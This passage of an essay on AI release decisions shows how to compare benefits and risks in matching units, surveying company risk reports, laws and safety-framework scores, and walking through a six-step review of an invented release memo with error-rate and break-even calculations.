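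½ × $100 billion − ½ × $80 billion = $10 billion

If it keeps control of the model and can withdraw it after one bad year, the expected value is

½ × $100 billion − ½ × $8 billion = $46 billion

Both calculations give benefits and harms equal weight. The $36 billion difference comes from being able to stop. An analyst who includes that difference and also multiplies irreversible harms by an extra factor may be counting the same thing twice. Some losses from delay are irreversible too, such as the death of a patient waiting for a cure, but extinction is different because nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

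Neither form of contractualism, in its simplest version, distinguishes scattered deaths from a catastrophe. One form considers each person's risk beforehand, which can be one in a million in both cases. The other considers people's complaints afterwards, and the strongest in both cases is that of one person who has died. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) rejects the most popular versions of both views and argues that preventing a small risk of serious harm to a large number of people should sometimes take priority.

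A regulator who thinks many deaths at once are worse than the same number in separate accidents can write that into a rule. The simple extension of HSE's limit would allow an accident with 1,000 deaths once in 100,000 years. If the permitted frequency fell with the square of the number of deaths instead, the limit would be once in two million years. That is 20 times as strict, and anyone who disagrees with that factor can see it and challenge it.

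### Stated weights and hidden weights

The mismatched comparison in the billion-user example also weights benefits and harms unequally. Comparing $50 billion in total benefits with one person's risk, worth $13, has the same effect as counting each dollar of harm as a billionth of a dollar of benefit. None of the philosophers above defends anything like that weight. Comparing one user's $50 with all 1,000 deaths makes the opposite mistake and multiplies the harm by a billion. A critic who believes that convenience can never outweigh a death can use Scanlon's and Voorhoeve's arguments for that belief, which other people can examine, instead of relying on a mismatched comparison.

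An unequal weight can be reasonable if the analyst states it, as HSE does when it favours safety over cost. A company could count every dollar of harm from its model twice because many of the people at risk never agreed to it. In the version where only users are at risk, the comparison would be $50 billion in benefits against $26 billion in weighted harm, and the release would still pass. A critic who counted harm five times would get $65 billion and oppose the release. The company and the critic could then argue about whether the right weight is two or five.

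## What the cases share and how a reviewer can test an argument

A company and its critics have to know what is counted on each side of the comparison before they can argue about how to weigh benefits against risks. The table below shows this for the main cases, and its last column gives the effect of putting both sides in the same units.

| Case | Unit for benefits | Unit for risks or costs | Baseline | Population | Does matching the units change the conclusion? |
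|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hormone therapy leaflet | Relative cut in colon cancer | Breast cancers per thousand women | Missing for the benefit | Women taking the therapy | Yes, if the two cancers are equally serious |
| US vaccine comparison, 2021 | Million second doses | Million second doses | No vaccination | Vaccinated people of one age group and sex | Already matched |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Whole company, in words | Type of catastrophe, mostly in words | Rest of the industry for benefits; mainly absolute for risks | The world | Unknown |
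| OpenAI's figures on ChatGPT users | Total people asking about health | Share of weekly users | None | ChatGPT users | OpenAI drew no conclusion from the pair |
| xAI's 2025 release rule | Whole release | Restricted test question | None | All users for benefits only | Unknown |
| Anthropic's weapons standard | The world | User or small team | Chance of success without the model | The world for benefits only | It could, if "significantly" refers to an absolute increase |
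| Clauses about competitors | Whole release | Risk added to that from rivals | Rivals' models, for risks only | Society | It can |
| Release of Claude Fable 5 | The world, in words | Test request or hour of testing | None | The world for benefits only | Unknown |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | Defensive task | Test request; campaigns in words | None | Vetted defenders for benefits | Unknown |
| California and New York laws | Whole state, in words | Single incident | Non-AI sources of information | State residents for benefits | No, because neither law requires a weighing |
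| EU code of practice | Whole EU, in words | One model's systemic risks | None | People in the EU | No, because benefits probably cannot excuse a risk |
| European Commission's 2021 analysis | In words | Total cost in euros | No AI Act | The EU | Unknown; the law breaks even at about €1 per resident |
| Bostrom's model | Years of life per person | Years of life per person | No superintelligence | People alive today | Already matched |
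| Proposed ban on superintelligence | Left out | Worst case for humanity | None | Humanity | It can, unless the risk is very high |

The leaflet is the only case where known figures reverse the impression the original wording gave. For most of the AI releases, nobody outside the company can tell whether the conclusion would still hold.

### Mismatches, missing numbers and defensible choices

In a true mismatch, both figures exist and a reader can convert one to match the other. For example, anyone who knows how many people use ChatGPT can convert OpenAI's 0.15% into 1.2 million people. A company that counts all of a model's benefits, but only the risk the model adds beyond that of its rivals' models, can also correct the mismatch by subtracting the benefits those models would have provided.

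A different problem in many of the cases is that one side has no number. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1, it rated the risks from automated research and from misalignment as "low", which a reader can't multiply by a population. A reviewer can ask for an estimate. Some may already exist, since Anthropic wrote in February that it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damages and sometimes reasons informally. A missing number doesn't always favour the company or the technology. In the European Commission's analysis, the benefits of regulation had no figure.

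Other differences in units are reasonable because the author chose the unit for a purpose other than weighing benefits against risks. OpenAI's percentages of users, tests of whether a model helps one person make a weapon, and separate rules for large disasters all have good uses. These choices cause problems only when someone compares the resulting figure with a total for society.

### What company frameworks leave out

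Missing numbers are common across the industry. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. A framework could score from 0%, for no mention, to 100% on each criterion. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

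| | Lowest | Median | Highest | Best score on every criterion combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 8% (Cohere) | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 5% (Cohere) | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |

The second row matters most because it includes how much risk a company will accept. None of the twelve companies expressed this as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not give the probability it would accept. Without that probability, nobody can calculate the expected harm and compare it with the expected benefits. The last column suggests that companies can't fix this just by copying each other, since even a framework that combined everyone's best practices would score only 39% on analysis and evaluation.

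Stelling and colleagues also report that no company set a measurable limit on how often its safeguards may fail. That seems a little unfair to xAI, whose limit of 1 restricted answer in 20 was at least measurable.

They scored what companies wrote, so a company with good internal practices and a vague framework would score badly. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for a 2025 version of its policy, before it introduced Risk Reports. None of the four groups of criteria covers benefits, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that a company weighs benefits and risks fairly.

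Companies also tend to judge risks one at a time. Ziosi and colleagues found that methods for combining them, and criteria for accepting the total, are often "absent or left implicit". Anthropic and xAI now promise an overall assessment as well, but don't give the details outsiders would need to check it.

Older industries have methods for combining different risks. The simplest is a weighted sum, and more elaborate ones account for how one risk can make another worse. Under a principle called "globally at least equivalent", a company may accept an increase in one risk if it reduces others by at least as much. Ziosi and colleagues are unsure how well these methods transfer to AI, where the harms include deaths, financial losses, declining trust and violations of rights. The principle also needs care because the people who benefit from the reduction may not be the people who face the increase.

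### Requirements for a consistent comparison

Each of the following requirements guards against a particular way of tilting a comparison, whether or not anyone intends it.

- Count both sides over the same population, or state who gains and who bears the risk. Otherwise a positive total can hide a loss to everyone who doesn't use the product. Anthropic names one population for both when it aims for benefits to exceed costs "from the perspective of the world at large".
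- Use the same period for both. Benefits and harms both accumulate, so whichever side covers more years will look larger.
- Use the same baseline and give it a date. Ziosi and colleagues list developers' baselines as human performance, an earlier state of the world, a company's previous model and competitors' models. An undated baseline can rise with every release. Stelling and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind once measured the acceleration of AI research against the rates of 2020–2024, but its next version refers only to "historical rates".
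- Treat uncertainty the same way. A developer that counts the cures it hopes for should also count the disasters it fears, and a critic who uses the worst case for harm should not limit the benefits to those already proven. Different standards of evidence can decide the answer before anyone looks at the evidence.
- Compare net benefits with net harms, so that offsetting amounts come off both sides and not just one.
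- Cover a comparable range of effects. A company that lists better mental health among its benefits should include damage to mental health among its risks, or the side with the longer list will tend to win.
- Add up the effects of successive models and of different companies' models, because increases that each look acceptable can still make a large total.
- State any unequal weight and the reason for it. Readers who disagree can then put in their own weight and see whether the answer changes.

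### A procedure for reviewers

A reviewer who has only the company's document can check it in six steps.

1. Underline every number and find its denominator, meaning what the number is per, over what period and compared with what. Underline words such as "low" and "rare" too, because they stand in for numbers.
2. Rewrite each claim per person and as a total. This usually takes one more figure, the exposure. If the company has left it out, ask for it.
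3. List the people who appear on only one side of the comparison.
4. Swap the framings, so that the benefits become a small amount per use and the harms become a total. If the argument no longer seems convincing, the wording was more persuasive than the facts.
5. Calculate how high the rate of harm would have to be for the conclusion to flip, and compare that with the evidence for the company's own rate.
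6. Write down what nobody can quantify, and whether it would probably help or hurt the case for release.

### A worked example

Suppose that a company circulates this invented memo before releasing an AI assistant:

> Over the next five years, our new assistant will save its 200 million users $60 billion in fees for help with bills, contracts and benefit claims. It makes a serious error in only one conversation in two million, half as often as our previous model. The risk that criminals will use it for a major attack is low, and similar models are already available. The benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

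The $60 billion is a total for all users over five years, before subtracting what they pay for the product. The error rate is per conversation, and "half as often" compares it with an older model. "Low" has no denominator. The company mentions rival models only where they make a risk look smaller.

The reviewer asks for the missing figures and learns that:

- Each user pays $20 a year and has 300 conversations a year.
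- Without the new assistant, the same people would have as many conversations with rival products. They would save $25 a year each after paying for them, and the rivals make one serious error in three million conversations.
- A serious error costs its victim $100,000 on average. In a third of cases the victim is not the user. One example is a tenant whose landlord relied on the assistant.
- The company's error rate comes from a trial of four million conversations, in which it found two serious errors.

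The users will have 60 billion conversations a year, so at the company's rate the assistant will make 30,000 serious errors a year. In matching units, the comparison is:

| | Per user, per year | All users, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Savings before paying for the product | $60 | $12 billion |
| Savings after paying | $40 | $8 billion |
| Savings beyond what rivals would provide | $15 | $3 billion |
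| Serious errors | 1 in 6,700, or $15 | 30,000, or $3 billion |
| Serious errors beyond what rivals would cause | 1 in 20,000, or $5 | 10,000, or $1 billion |

Leaving aside the major attack, the release passes on either baseline. Its benefits are $8 billion against harms of $3 billion in absolute terms, and $3 billion against $1 billion compared with rivals. The company's claim about its previous model is true but leaves out the growth in use. If that model had 50 million users who talked to it as often as the new model's users will, it made 15,000 serious errors a year, and the new model will make twice as many even with half the error rate.

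About 10,000 of the people harmed each year will be non-users, who are not included in the company's account of the benefits. Most potential victims of a major attack are also non-users left out of that account.

With the framings swapped, the memo would read: "The assistant saves users 20 cents per conversation. Over five years it will make 150,000 serious errors, 50,000 of which will hurt someone else." The facts are the same, but few executives would still call the conclusion clear.

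To find where the conclusion flips, the reviewer starts with the $3 billion in added savings, which would offset 30,000 added errors. Rivals would have made 20,000 anyway, so the assistant can make 50,000 a year before it does more harm than good. That is one in 1.2 million conversations, not far from the company's estimate of one in two million. Because the company found only two errors in its trial, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is very wide. The first and last rows below are its two ends:

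| True error rate | Serious errors per year | Yearly effect compared with rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 16.5 million | 3,600 | $4.6 billion gain |
| 1 in 2 million | 30,000 | $2 billion gain |
| 1 in 1.2 million | 50,000 | None |
| 1 in 550,000 | 109,000 | $5.9 billion loss |

Nobody at the company can estimate the chance of a major attack, but the reviewer can work out how large an increase in that chance would cancel the assistant's $2 billion advantage. If an attack would cost $200 billion, an increase of one percentage point a year would be enough. The company then has to explain why it thinks the increase is smaller. The reviewer also notes that $100,000 may not cover the full harm of losing a home, which counts against the release, and that the company left out the time its users save, which counts in favour.

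The argument measures benefits and risks in different units. With matching units, the conclusion still holds at the company's own error rate, but the trial was far too small to justify the word "clearly".

### Putting benefits inside the safety case

The usual outline of a safety case has no place for benefits, so a developer following it would not have to discuss most of this. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes including benefits. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded", which means weighing safety alongside other ethical principles, connecting the technical evidence to its social setting, and keeping to the established methods of safety engineering.

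The safety case has an ethical argument at the top, then arguments about each complete system in use, then arguments about the AI models inside those systems. The ethical argument uses four principles from medicine: do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy and act justly. The developer argues separately that the system brings benefits, that it causes no unjustified harm and that it does not unduly restrict people's autonomy.

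A "Justice Argument" then brings together the benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy. Its main claim is that these are distributed equitably among everyone affected. To support it, the developer has to justify the trade-offs, show that the system does not entrench existing inequalities, and rule out unacceptable combinations of roles, such as bearing risk while getting no benefit.

This would require the company in the invented memo to give evidence for its $60 billion in the same document as its evidence about errors, so that the same reviewers could question both. The company would also need a separate argument about the tenants and other non-users, because a favourable total would not show that they had been treated fairly.

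Habli and colleagues do not specify which units to use or how to add up benefits and risks, though, so a developer could still write "$60 billion" in one part of the safety case and "one in two million" in another. They illustrate the ethical argument mainly with a robot that helps people get dressed at home, whose developers can list nearly everyone it affects. For a frontier model, that list might include everyone alive. Read strictly, the rule about groups that bear only risk would block most releases unless the company could show that non-users gain indirectly.

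A better outline also doesn't guarantee a better decision. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics who find little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. They add that a safety case can become mere paperwork, a danger highlighted by the review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft.

### The danger of false precision

Many experts would object that this procedure forces people to invent numbers. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk scores can hide uncertainty and create false precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk. They also consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions that involve high uncertainty and harms nobody can quantify, and the decision to release a frontier model involves both.

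The problem is worst for human extinction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, notes that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. Multiplying infinity by any probability above zero still gives infinity, so no finite benefit could justify a release. But delaying AI might also carry a tiny chance of extinction, for example by leaving people defenceless against another threat. The same reasoning would forbid the delay, so treating the severity as infinite gives no guidance. Economists and philosophers who compare finite numbers of lives, as Jones and Bostrom do, can at least disagree about something specific.

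For less extreme harms, the objection is a good reason to avoid single figures. "30,000 serious errors a year" sounds more certain than "between 3,600 and 109,000", but only the range fairly summarizes the invented trial. A company that writes "low" instead of giving numbers has still made an uncertain estimate, and others can't check it. According to Ziosi and colleagues, existing standards call for comparable scales but allow several values instead of a single total, so a reviewer can keep deaths, money and violations of rights in separate rows.

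Ranges can be falsely precise too. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's seemingly wide range for new biological weapons is wide enough, because a range calculated from one model of a threat does not allow for the chance that the model is wrong.

A break-even value is less open to this criticism. The memo's reviewer only had to ask whether the assistant might raise the chance of a major attack by a percentage point, not estimate the chance itself. If informed people could reasonably disagree about the answer, the calculation has not settled the matter, and the company should say that it is relying on judgment.

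It can also look for an option that does reasonably well whichever estimate is right. Ziosi and colleagues mention one such method, robust decision making. Planners use it for climate and disaster risks, testing each option against many possible futures instead of choosing the best one for a single forecast.

The company in the example could first release its assistant to 1.6 million people for a month, producing 40 million conversations. If it found 20 serious errors, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval would be about one in 1.3 million, just below the break-even rate. If the company's estimate is right, the month's delay would give up about $170 million in net gains. If the true rate is at the bad end of the range, a full release would lose about $490 million a month until the company noticed. The company would learn much less from a trial about the risk of a major attack, since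 the criminals who might attempt one may not be among the 1.6 million people.
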